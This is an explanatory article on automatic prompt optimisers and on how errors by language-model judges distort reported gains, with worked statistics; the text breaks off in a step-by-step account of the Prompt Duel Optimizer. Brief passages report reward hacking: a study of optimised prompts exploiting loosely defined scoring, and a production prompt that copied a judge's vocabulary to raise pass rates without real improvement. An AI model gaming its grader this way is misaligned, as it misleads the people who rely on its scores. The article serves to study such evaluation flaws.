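# Using a stronger language model to grade outputs, and what it does to reported prompt-optimisation results

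## How prompts are optimised and graded by language models

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to a prompt. The prompt usually combines a user's question or document with instructions on how to handle it, and the wording of those instructions can change the answers a good deal. Prompt optimisation is an automatic search for instructions that make a model score higher on a task. The search changes only the instructions, not the model's internal parameters, so it also works on commercial models that outsiders can query but not retrain.

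Prompt optimisation requires a way to score outputs. A few lines of code can compare a model's answer to a competition maths problem with the right one. Code can't grade a poem or a letter of advice this way, and human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use another language model as the judge, and many choose one more capable than the model that wrote the answers. The size of a published improvement then depends on the judge as well as on the new prompt.

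### One loop, step by step

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe an optimiser of that name (short for Genetic-Pareto) whose loop contains most of the parts that other optimisers share. One of their tasks is HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Their system retrieves articles, summarises them, writes a further search query and then answers. They took 150 examples for training, 300 for a validation set, on which GEPA compares candidate prompts, and 300 for a held-out set, which plays no part in writing or choosing prompts. The search runs like this:

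1. The search begins with a starting prompt, often a bare one. For the step that writes the second query it was "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." GEPA scores the system with its starting prompts on the whole validation set.
2. GEPA draws three training examples at random. The task model, which answers the task under the prompt on trial, works through them, and GEPA records its reasoning and outputs.
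3. A metric gives each answer a number from 0 to 1. A feedback function can add a written comment. On HotpotQA the comment lists the relevant articles that the system has yet to find.
4. The optimiser model, a language model that reads these records, scores and comments, writes a new version of the instructions.
5. The task model answers the same three examples under the new version. If the average score does not rise, GEPA discards the version. If it does, the version joins a pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on all the validation examples.
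6. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool to develop next and returns to step 2.
7. When the budget of runs is gone, GEPA returns the candidate with the best validation average, and the researchers score that one on the held-out set.

With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, doing the task, the held-out score on HotpotQA rose from 38 to 69. The gain, meaning the optimised prompt's score minus the starting prompt's score under the same grader, was therefore 31 points. The one-line instruction for the second query grew into a long brief with specific advice, such as searching for the wider region when the summary covers only a small parish.

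The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 6. A search that always develops the prompt with the highest average score tends to get stuck refining one idea. GEPA instead keeps every candidate that has the top score on at least one validation example. It removes candidates dominated by another, then draws from the rest at random, with each candidate's probability proportional to the number of examples on which it has the top score. On four tasks with Qwen3 8B, a small open model, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always developing the current best prompt.

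The goal has a compact mathematical form. Let p be the prompt, x an input, m the grading material that comes with x (a correct answer, a marking scheme, a set of software tests) and μ the metric. Write Φ(x; p) for the system's output on x under p. The optimiser looks for

p* = arg max over p of E[ μ( Φ(x; p), m ) ],

the prompt with the highest expected score over the kind of inputs the task contains. Nothing about the answers counts except what μ registers. When a judge supplies μ, the search maximises the judge's score, and the answers improve only so far as that score tracks their quality.

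Grading affects GEPA at three points: the comments guide the rewrite, a comparison on three examples determines whether the rewrite is kept, and the validation average determines which prompt is chosen. Most of the budget goes on validation, as Agrawal and colleagues note. Choosing the highest of many validation averages favours prompts that happened to suit those examples, so the final figure has to come from fresh ones. Using fresh examples does not correct for mistakes the grader makes on both sets.

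### ProTeGi, MIPROv2 and SPO

Other optimisers follow the same general procedure but write or choose candidate prompts differently. ProTeGi, introduced by Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023) in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, collects the task model's errors and has a language model write a criticism of the prompt that could explain them. The language model then edits the prompt to fix the fault. ProTeGi keeps the four most promising prompts after each round and uses a sampling scheme to limit evaluations of weak ones.

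*Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs* (Opsahl-Ong, Ryan et al., 2024) introduced MIPRO, the optimiser from which MIPROv2 was developed. MIPROv2 first drafts a set of instructions and worked examples, then uses a statistical model to choose which combinations to test next, based on trial scores. The worked examples come from the system's own runs, and only runs that score above a threshold qualify, so the grader affects both what goes into the prompt and which prompt is selected.

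*Self-Supervised Prompt Optimization* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes SPO, a method that needs no correct answers. The optimiser model rewrites the best prompt so far, and the task model answers three questions using the new version. A judge model then compares these answers with the earlier ones, and the prompt that produced the better set is kept. The judge repeats the comparison four times in random order to reduce bias. Xiang and colleagues argue that the remaining bias does not affect the overall trend, because the verdict only serves as a reference for the next round. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, in which the verdict alone decides which prompt is kept.

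### The four roles

A language model can fill four roles in this process: the task model, the optimiser model, the search judge and the reporting judge. The search judge's scores or comments guide the search, and the reporting judge's scores appear in the published comparison. An error by the search judge can change which prompt the search finds, while an error by the reporting judge changes only the prompt's published score.

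One model can fill several roles. In GEPA's main runs, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote its own prompts. In one of SPO's tests, on a set of navigation puzzles called BBH-Navigate, GPT-4o-mini did the task, wrote the prompts and did the judging during the search. This arrangement scored 97.8, the highest of any combination that Xiang and colleagues tried. The score was based on known answers, so GPT-4o-mini did not grade the final results. If it had, readers could not have told whether the prompt was better or only better suited to what GPT-4o-mini tends to score highly.

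With four roles, "stronger" can also refer to several different comparisons. A judge may be stronger than the task model but weaker than the optimiser model, or stronger than another judge but no stronger than the model whose answers it marks. A paper that mentions only "a strong judge" doesn't specify which model the judge is stronger than.

### Forms of grading

Many benchmark tasks need no judge. AIME, an American mathematics competition, has definite answers. HoVer tests whether a system retrieved the right Wikipedia articles to verify a claim, and a program can compare its list with the correct one. Code can also check IFBench's constraints, such as answering only yes or no, or using a word at least three times. ProTeGi's four tasks were all classification (hate speech, false statements, sarcasm and attempts to make a model break its rules). Pryzant and colleagues scored them against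 existing labels with F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. PUPA is the exception among GEPA's six tasks. It requires a system to answer a user well without leaking private details to an outside model, and part of its score is for the quality of the response, which is a matter of judgement.

A judge can guide the search even on a task with exact answers. On five such benchmarks, with GPT-4o-mini as both search judge and task model, SPO's prompts averaged 66.9, compared with 61.6 for the bare question and 66.6 for OPRO, an earlier optimiser that uses the correct answers during its search. The 0.3-point difference between the optimisers is too small to rank them. SPO's 5.3-point gain over the bare question cannot come from a lenient judge in the final scoring, because the final outputs were scored against answer keys.

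For tasks without a key, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the forms of grading that most later work uses:

- In single-answer grading the judge sees one answer and gives it a score, for example from 1 to 10. This is cheap when there are many prompts to compare. It can miss small differences, and the scores may shift when the judge model changes.
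- In pairwise comparison the judge sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie. Small differences show up more easily, but the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. The order of the answers can also sway the judge. Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only when the same answer won twice.
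- In reference-guided grading the judge also sees a model solution. A reference can accompany either a score or a comparison.

A reference answer matters most when the answer being graded could mislead the judge. In a test on ten maths questions, each run with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 graded a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary grading instructions. This fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved the problem separately and was then given its own solution as the reference. The judge can therefore write the reference itself, but any mistakes in its solution carry over into the grading.

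### How model grading became normal

In mid-2023, users clearly preferred some chatbots to others, but the standard multiple-choice benchmarks barely separated them, and older formulas that count the words an answer shares with a reference did not work on open questions. Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, collected answers from six models, and had 58 people, most of them graduate students, choose between pairs of answers. GPT-4's choices matched the human choices 85% of the time, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

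That comparison did much to make the practice respectable, but it has limits that matter for prompt optimisation. Both percentages leave out ties. When ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are counted, agreement on the opening questions falls to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Agreement also rose with the gap between the two models being compared, from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A prompt-optimisation study usually compares one model under two prompts, which is more like comparing closely matched models unless the gain is large.

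Researchers working on prompt optimisation adopted the method within months. In *Black-Box Prompt Optimization*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained a small model, BPO, to rewrite users' prompts without a separate search for each task. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3, an early Anthropic model, each compared answers to the original and rewritten prompts. With gpt-3.5-turbo answering, the rewritten prompts won more often than they lost by 22.0 percentage points under GPT-4 and by 19.3 under Claude, averaged over four question sets. This margin, the pairwise counterpart of a gain in score, counts a slight preference as much as a strong one. The 2.7-point gap is not a clean measure of how the judges differ, because they had different grading instructions and only GPT-4 could call a tie.

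The same paper contains an early example of a frontier model grading answers against references it had written. To compare BPO with OPRO, Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write new reference answers from human-written originals, then grade the competing answers from 1 to 10 against those references.

General benchmarks also came to use language models as judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) describes a test built on 500 hard prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between anonymous models. A GPT-4 judge compares each model's answer with one from a different version of GPT-4. *FairJudge* (February 2026) calls model judging a "practical paradigm" and points to a line of models that researchers had trained or adapted as judges, including JudgeLM and Prometheus.

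### Who judges now

Recent papers assign the roles in quite different ways.

| Work | Task model | Optimiser model | Search judge | Reporting judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues, tasks with known answers | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | None (answer keys) |
| Xiang and colleagues, MT-Bench | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
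| Biddulph and Carroll | Qwen3-30B-A3B | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude 4.5 Opus | GPT-5-mini | Mostly GPT-5 |

For open-ended tasks, Xiang and colleagues used the writing, roleplay and humanities categories of MT-Bench, which hold ten questions each. They used a cheap judge during the prompt search and a stronger one from the same developer's model family for the reported results. GPT-4o-mini with an optimised prompt often beat larger models when GPT-4o judged the outputs. There was no answer key to check this result against, and GPT-4o was grading a closely related model, so some of the result could come from self-preference, the tendency of a judge to rate its own or related models' outputs above their merit.

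In the simplest case, *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (Wu, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, to write the prompts, act as judge during the search and give the final scores in its main experiments.

Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, gave the roles to separate models. They ran GEPA on tasks whose scoring they deliberately left open to exploitation, to see whether the optimised prompts would describe the exploit explicitly. They used the most advanced models they could get as optimisers, because the optimiser runs far less often than the task model and its quality matters a great deal. They chose GPT-5-mini as the search judge for efficiency, because it has to score answers throughout the run. GPT-5 made most of the final measurements, so the reporting judge was stronger than the search judge, though older than GPT-5.2,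 which wrote some of the prompts. They kept GPT-5-mini where a component of the final score had to be directly comparable with the score from the search, so that a change of judge could not be mistaken for a change in the answers.

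## How errors in grading change a comparison between two methods

Biddulph and Carroll kept the same judge throughout the comparison for some of their scores, but a single judge may still treat two methods differently. Simple arithmetic shows when the judge's errors cancel out, when they shrink the gap between the methods and when they reverse the ranking. It applies to comparisons of two prompts, two optimisers or two models.

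### Bias that cancels and bias that doesn't

Suppose the answers from method A deserve an average score of T(A), and the judge gives them M(A). The judge's bias towards A is the difference, b(A) = M(A) − T(A). With the same notation for B,

M(A) − M(B) = [T(A) − T(B)] + [b(A) − b(B)].

The measured gap between two methods is the true gap plus the difference between the judge's biases on each method. A judge that takes a point off every answer doesn't change the gap, because the point cancels out. If it takes a point off method A's answers but only half a point off method B's, A's measured lead shrinks by half a point.

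Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, suggests the same subtraction for an optimised prompt, taking the amount by which the judge overrates it minus the amount by which the judge overrated the starting prompt. A gain can therefore be accurate even when both scores are far too high, or it can be almost all bias. In one production system that Wahi describes, a prompt change raised the share of written rationales that the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision at identifying defects did not change.

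A judge's strictness is often harmless when comparing methods. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports that changing the judge shifted the level of the scores but preserved the order of the systems. These offsets can still be very large. On the MT-Bench questions, *CyclicJudge* (2026) attributes more than 94% of the variance in benchmark scores to the judges' offsets at its default setting. If a different judge scored each method, the difference between their scores would mostly reflect the judges.

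Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured biases on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two fairly small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote out their reasoning. The judge read it without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the right answer. With Mistral Large as the judge, the percentages came out like this:

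| Subject | Gemma 3, true / judged | Qwen 2.5, true / judged | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.4 / 72.3 | 30.8 / 69.8 | +2.6 | +2.5 |
| Maths | 73.8 / 77.6 | 73.5 / 82.2 | +0.3 | −4.6 |
| Biology | 76.6 / 69.9 | 71.8 / 82.6 | +4.8 | −12.7 |

In law the judge more than doubled both scores, but the gap between them was almost exactly right because the two biases were nearly equal. Fiedler attributes this to luck. With a second judge, Gemma 4 31B, the gap on the same law questions was −4.0. In maths the first judge turned a near-tie into a lead for Qwen, with a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero. In biology it lowered Gemma 3's score by 6.7 points and raised Qwen's by 10.8, which reversed their order. Gemma 4 31B also reversed the order in biology, with a gap of −11.5. Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable judgements, since a model can reach the right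 letter by bad reasoning, and the answer key then counts a sensible rejection as an error.

### Pass or fail: how the gap shrinks

With pass/fail grading it is possible to see where the bias comes from. A judge can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. Its sensitivity, s, is the share of right answers that it passes. Its false-pass rate, f, is the share of wrong answers that it passes. (Many papers give specificity instead, which is 1 − f.) If a method is right on a share θ of cases, the judge on average reports a pass rate of

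p = sθ + f(1 − θ) = f + (s − f)θ.

Subtracting θ gives the bias, f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ, the form used in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). The first term is credit given to wrong answers, and the second is credit withheld from right ones. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) splits a judge's bias towards its own answers in the same way, into "unearned credit" and "unrecognized merit".

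Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the direction of the bias depends on how good the method is. A weak method's score comes out too high because the judge has many wrong answers to pass by mistake, while a strong method's score comes out too low because the judge has many right answers to fail. The two errors balance when the method's true accuracy θ equals f / (f + 1 − s), where f is the share of wrong answers the judge passes and s is the share of right answers it passes.

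Now let the judge have the same s and f for both methods. Subtracting one pass rate from the other removes the lone f, and

p(A) − p(B) = (s − f) × [θ(A) − θ(B)].

The measured gap between two methods is the true gap multiplied by s − f, where s is the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it passes) and f is its false-pass rate (the share of wrong answers it passes). *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and identifies s − f as Youden's J, a statistic from diagnostic testing. J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes right and wrong answers equally often.

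Suppose method A is right on 60% of cases and method B on 55%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a false-pass rate of 0.2 for both. The measured scores are then 0.9 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 62.0% for A and 0.9 × 55% + 0.2 × 45% = 58.5% for B. A still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 5 points to 3.5 because it is multiplied by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

A fallible judge with the same error rates for both methods can still bias their scores by different amounts. Here the judge overstates A's score by 2.0 points and B's by 3.5, because B has more wrong answers for it to pass. Such a judge therefore narrows the measured gap between the methods, as long as s is larger than f.

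### When the wrong method wins

Suppose B's answers are written in a confident, well-organised style that makes their mistakes harder to spot, and the judge's false-pass rate for B rises to 0.3. B's pass rate becomes 0.9 × 55% + 0.3 × 45% = 63.0%, which is higher than A's.

| Judge | A (60% right) | B (55% right) | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 60.0% | 55.0% | +5.0 |
| s = 0.9 and f = 0.2 for both | 62.0% | 58.5% | +3.5 |
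| Same, but f = 0.3 for B | 62.0% | 63.0% | −1.0 |

If A is the starting prompt and B is the optimised one, the last row is a case where optimisation made the answers 5 points worse but the reported score rose by 1 point.

For the general condition, give each method its own error rates. B's pass rate equals what B would have scored under A's rates, plus some extra credit:

E = [s(B) − s(A)] × θ(B) + [f(B) − f(A)] × [1 − θ(B)].

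When A is truly better, the judge puts B first if

E > [s(A) − f(A)] × [θ(A) − θ(B)].

The right-hand side is the true gap after shrinking, which is 3.5 points in the example. B is wrong on 45% of cases, so the grader's false-pass rate on B's outputs has to rise by 3.5 / 0.45 = 7.8 points, from 20% to 27.8%, to erase A's measured lead. The lead also disappears if the grader's sensitivity is 96.4% on B's outputs and 90% on A's.

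Which kind of error matters more depends on how accurate the methods are. If B is right on 90% of cases, a 10-point difference in false-pass rates moves the gap by only 1 point, while a 10-point difference in sensitivity moves it by 9. The biology reversal came from the difference in sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, while its false-pass rates were much closer, at 60.5% and 65.2%. Based on these rates, which Fiedler estimated on a separate third of the questions, Qwen's expected lead is about 16 points, not far from the 12.7 measured with the judge.

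The same thing happens in pairwise comparison. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, model a judge that responds to an answer's quality q and also to a style feature x, such as elaboration, with weight c. Counting wins then ranks answers by q + cx. B overtakes a better A whenever

q(A) − q(B) < c × [x(B) − x(A)],

and further comparisons only confirm the wrong order. To test this, they built 30 answers out of true and false statements, and gave some of them extra clauses that sounded authoritative but had no content. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, win counts recovered only half of the true top five, however many comparisons it made. GPT-4o-mini, which Xiang and colleagues used as their search judge, chose the elaborated version in every pair with equal content.

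The most advanced judges that Xu and colleagues tried did not have this bias. But Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that stronger judges reduced the effects of length and position without removing them. They tested different judges, from the Qwen3 and MiniMax lines, so both findings can be right. The verdicts alone can't reveal the bias, because an elaborate answer that wins on style produces the same record of wins as one that wins on merit. Telling them apart requires an additional test, such as showing the judge the same content in two styles.

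### Random error

So far the arithmetic has dealt with averages over unlimited cases. A real comparison has a few hundred, and chance moves the gap as well. For n independent cases per method, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance variation) is

SE = √{ [p(A)(1 − p(A)) + p(B)(1 − p(B))] / n }.

With 500 cases and pass rates of 62.0% and 58.5%, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured 3.5-point gap, from about −2.6 to +9.6. Even if a perfect judge had measured the full 5-point gap, the interval would still have included zero.

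When grading errors shrink the gap between two methods, it takes more cases to distinguish that gap from sampling noise. A 5-point gap equals 1.96 standard errors at about 750 cases per method. If the judge shrinks the gap to 3.5 points, it takes about 1,500. As a rule of thumb, a judge that multiplies the gap by J needs 1/J² times as many cases as a perfect judge, as long as the pass rates stay in the middle of the range.

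Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends scoring both methods on the same cases and analysing the difference on each one. The variance of the gap is then

[Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)] / n.

The covariance is usually positive, because the same questions tend to be hard for both methods, and this reduces the variance of the gap between them. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the reduction on more than 100,000 pairs of models. On most benchmarks, the standard error of a paired gap was about the same as that of a single model's score, which is smaller than the unpaired standard error by a factor of roughly √2. In the running example, the standard error would fall from 3.1 points to 2.2, and the interval around 3.5 would still include zero. The reduction may be larger for two prompts on one model, since Wang expects pairing to help more when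 the systems are similar.

Averaging several answers to each question removes some of the remaining noise. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference is 11 points without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with pairing and averaging. But the repeated answers don't count as extra cases. Miller found that treating related questions as independent made the standard error on one reading benchmark a third of what it should have been. The two parts of an MT-Bench question are related in the same way.

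Testing more cases does not remove bias in the grading. In the example where the ranking is reversed, B's 1-point lead would look like a tie with 500 cases, so readers probably wouldn't conclude that B is better. With 40,000 cases per method, the standard error falls to about 0.3 points, and B's lead looks statistically significant even though A is the better method.

Ordinary standard errors also leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in two applications, on safety and ideology, they were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that included such choices. Asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for varying the judge or its instructions. Yang and colleagues report that repeated samples add little when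 their errors are correlated.

### Scores near the ceiling

A very lenient judge has a small J. Suppose it passes 98% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. A now scores 90.8% and B 89.9%, so the true 5-point gap shrinks to 0.9 points. Each method would need more than 8,000 independent cases for that gap to equal 1.96 standard errors, compared with 750 under a perfect judge. A very strict judge that passes 20% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones shrinks the gap by the same amount, with scores of 12.8% and 11.9%.

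The same problem occurs on a scale from 1 to 10. If the judge gives 9 or 10 to any competent answer, a prompt that turns competent answers into excellent ones can raise the score by at most one point. The judge withholds more credit from the better method, so the two biases in the first equation don't cancel. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), which examines model judges for search engines, warns that lenient labels can inflate scores and mask subtle differences between systems.

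The both-orders rule that Zheng and colleagues used guards against position bias, but it also turns some real preferences into ties. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) raises the general concern that correcting for bias may turn moderate quality differences into ties and so understate real improvements.

Easy questions can also create a ceiling. If the model answers nearly every question correctly with either prompt, the true gap between the prompts on that test is small, whichever judge grades the answers. Harder questions would help in that case, but not when the ceiling comes from a judge that gives almost every answer full marks.

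### Why high agreement can go with the wrong order

Researchers usually validate a judge by measuring how often it agrees with people, as GPT-4 did 85% of the time on MT-Bench. The judge in the reversed example grades 86% of A's answers and 81% of B's correctly, which would look respectable in a published validation. But an agreement rate doesn't show whether the judge's mistakes were accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones, and an overall rate also doesn't show which method the mistakes favour.

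Dorner and colleagues work out how large this bias can be. Suppose the judge grades 85% of each method's answers correctly. If all its mistakes on A are right answers marked wrong, and all its mistakes on B are wrong answers marked right, A's score drops from 60% to 45% and B's rises from 55% to 70%. In general, an agreement rate of r allows a bias of up to 1 − r in either direction, so the order is guaranteed to be right only when the true gap is above 2(1 − r). At 85% agreement, that means gaps above 30 points. For a 5-point gap, agreement would have to exceed 97.5% for both methods. These are worst cases, and real errors partly offset each other, but the two biases in the biology example were still 17.5 points apart.

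One-sided errors are especially likely when the judge is weaker than every method it grades. Dorner and colleagues consider a judge that grades yes/no questions against its own answers, and they assume that every method is right wherever the judge is right. The methods' accuracy can then differ only on questions the judge gets wrong, where it marks right answers as mistakes, so it ranks the methods in exactly the reverse order. Real models don't meet the assumption perfectly. When Llama 3 70B's answers were used as the key for MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the ranking of ten leading models was badly scrambled but not fully reversed, even though Llama was right on 79% of the questions.

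The judge with higher overall agreement can also be the one that shrinks gaps more. Collot and colleagues compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 8.3% of which break a safety rule. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and wrongly flags 15% of the acceptable responses, so its J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.61. The second catches 57% and wrongly flags 8%, for a J of 0.49. The second therefore shrinks gaps more, yet it has the higher accuracy, 90% against 85%, only because acceptable responses are so common. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, also depends on how common each kind of response is.

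They then simulated 100,000 choices among three judges. Choosing the judge with the highest J identified the best one for ranking models 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for choosing by accuracy. Each simulated judge had the same error rates for every model, so the simulation covers shrinking differences between models and the effects of chance, but not reversals caused by style.

Some researchers check whether a judge ranks a whole set of systems as people do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* points out that a high correlation with human rankings is easier to reach when the set is large and varied. A judge can separate strong systems from weak ones and still fail to order the top few, so a high correlation gives little assurance that it can correctly compare two versions of one prompt.

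The effect of grading errors on a ranking depends on whether they favour some systems over others. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) tested several sources of relevance labels for search results and compared the resulting rankings of search systems using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On some test sets, labels from a simple text-similarity rule agreed poorly with human labels but produced a similar ranking, with a tau above 0.85. Labels from BM25, a keyword-matching formula, gave a negative tau because BM25 gave the highest marks to passages that BM25-like systems retrieve.

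A ranking of a few systems may not show whether a judge's errors are random. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) used five judges to compare nine systems and found that every judge's tau was within the range that randomly placed errors would produce, but it notes that this does not prove the errors were random. A comparison of two prompts has only one pair to order, so it gives even less information about the judge.

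### How far a judge can replace labels

With trusted human labels for a sample of answers, researchers can estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues asked how many labels the judge then saves. They considered every unbiased estimate of one model's score that combines a random sample of labelled answers with any number of judge verdicts. The verdicts can multiply the effective number of labels by at most

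1 / (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the truth across that model's answers. Suppose the judge's agreement with the truth is at least 50% but no higher than the model's own score, as may happen when an older judge grades a new and better model. Then ρ² cannot exceed one half, and the factor cannot exceed 2. In that case 250 labels plus a million verdicts are worth no more than 500 labels.

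A better judge does not necessarily raise the factor far above this limit. In the running example, the judge is correct on 86% of A's answers while A is right on only 60%, so the theorem does not apply, but ρ² is 0.499 and the factor is therefore still about 2. With pass/fail verdicts on MMLU and MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found factors above 2 only when the leading models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of pass/fail verdicts helped somewhat. The factor could still be larger on tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it.

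## What a stronger judge gets right that a weaker one misses

A judge's capability matters most when an answer can be wrong and still read well. A judge can mark an answer down for rudeness or a missing heading from the text alone, but to mark down a fluent answer with the wrong result, it has to recall the correct result or work it out.

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, gave the same judges both kinds of work. JudgeBench contains 350 pairs of answers to hard questions in general knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, and one answer in each pair is objectively right. On pairs from MT-Bench, the judge has to pick the answer that people preferred. These are the percentages of correct choices, where guessing would score 50:

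| Judge | JudgeBench (which is right) | MT-Bench (which people preferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.6 | 81.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.1 | 82.6 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7 | not tested |

A model with 4 billion parameters came within two points of GPT-5.6 at predicting preferences but was 19 points behind at finding the right answer. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) shows a similar contrast in physics marking. Models did well without reference material when grading scientific plots, where the features to check were visible on the page. On structured questions, their marks improved when they had a correct solution and got worse when they had a false one.

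Even the best judges once struggled with hard pairs. GPT-4o often did only slightly better than guessing on JudgeBench, according to the review *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Part of the improvement since then comes from letting the judge reason before it decides. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-4B from 65.6% to 84.0%, about level with GPT-5.6 without reasoning. Readers therefore need to know a judge's reasoning setting, as well as its name, to tell how strong it is.

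### Grading as solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no reference answer. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c, and passes the answer in front of it only if the two match. When the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to land on any of the wrong answers. If the question has k possible answers, the judge passes a share c of right answers and (1 − c)/(k − 1) of wrong ones. Youden's J, the factor by which a pass/fail judge shrinks a true gap, is then

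J = c − (1 − c) / (k − 1).

A judge that can solve 70% of a set of four-option questions shrinks a true 5-point gap between two methods to 3 points. A judge that can solve 40% shrinks it to 1 point, and one that can solve only 25%, which is the rate for guessing, can't tell the methods apart. With free-text answers, independent mistakes by the judge and the method rarely match, so the fraction of the gap that remains is close to the fraction of questions the judge can solve.

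A judge needs to be able to solve the task, but that isn't enough. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the task model, it passes more wrong answers than the formula predicts. Models trained on similar data are likely to share mistakes in this way.

Chen and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet on answers from real optimisation runs. It could solve only 26.7% of a set of five-option research maths questions, where guessing would get 20%. When it scored a right and a wrong answer to the same question, it scored the right one higher 48.9% of the time, counting ties as half, so its scores were no better than chance at telling them apart. It could solve 56.7% of the factual questions, and on those it scored the right answer higher 73.5% of the time by the same measure.

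A benchmark score can make a judge look more capable than it is. Chen and colleagues found that Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate science questions, was 84.0% when they left out the questions on which it ran out of space before answering, and 62.6% when they counted those as failures. A safer check is to have the judge answer questions from the task itself and count every failure.

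The model underestimates a judge's accuracy when a simple check can expose a mistake, such as a wrong unit or one faulty step in a proof. It also doesn't apply to open-ended work, which has no single right answer.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges agreed more closely with human experts on questions the judges had answered correctly themselves. The study used 160 questions with reference answers written by finance professionals, plus 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and collected three human verdicts on each of 1,200 model responses. The judges then chose between a right and a wrong response. GPT-4o's choices agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on questions it had got wrong. For Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, the figures were 0.67 and −0.08.

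Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found that judges often solved the problem themselves and compared the answer with their own solution. On hard problems, the judge had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases where it rejected a correct answer.

### The Prompt Duel Optimizer

Wu and colleagues' work shows the effect of judge strength on a prompt search most clearly. Their Prompt Duel Optimizer (PDO) does not need to be given correct answers. In each duel, the task model answers the same question under two prompts, and the judge picks the better answer. PDO looks for the prompt with the highest Copeland score, which is the number of rival prompts it beats in more than half of their duels. This score still gives a winner when no prompt beats all the others, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

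Judging every pair of prompts on every question would cost too much. The 20 starting prompts in one set of experiments formed 190 pairs, and the budget was 750 duels, or about four per pair. PDO allocates them by Double Thompson Sampling, a method from the study of bandit problems, which ask how to divide limited trials among uncertain options. For each pair of prompts i and j, PDO counts the wins W(i, j) and W(j, i). It represents the chance that i beats j by the distribution Beta(W(i, j) + 1, W(j, i) + 1), which narrows as results come in. A round has four steps:

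1. PDO makes an optimistic estimate of each prompt's win rate against each rival. This is the observed rate plus √(α log t / N), where t is the round, N is the number of duels between the two so far and α is 1.2. It keeps the prompts that would beat the most rivals on these estimates.
2. For each prompt that it kept, PDO draws a random win rate against every rival from the Beta distributions. The prompt with the most draws of at least one half becomes the first duellist.
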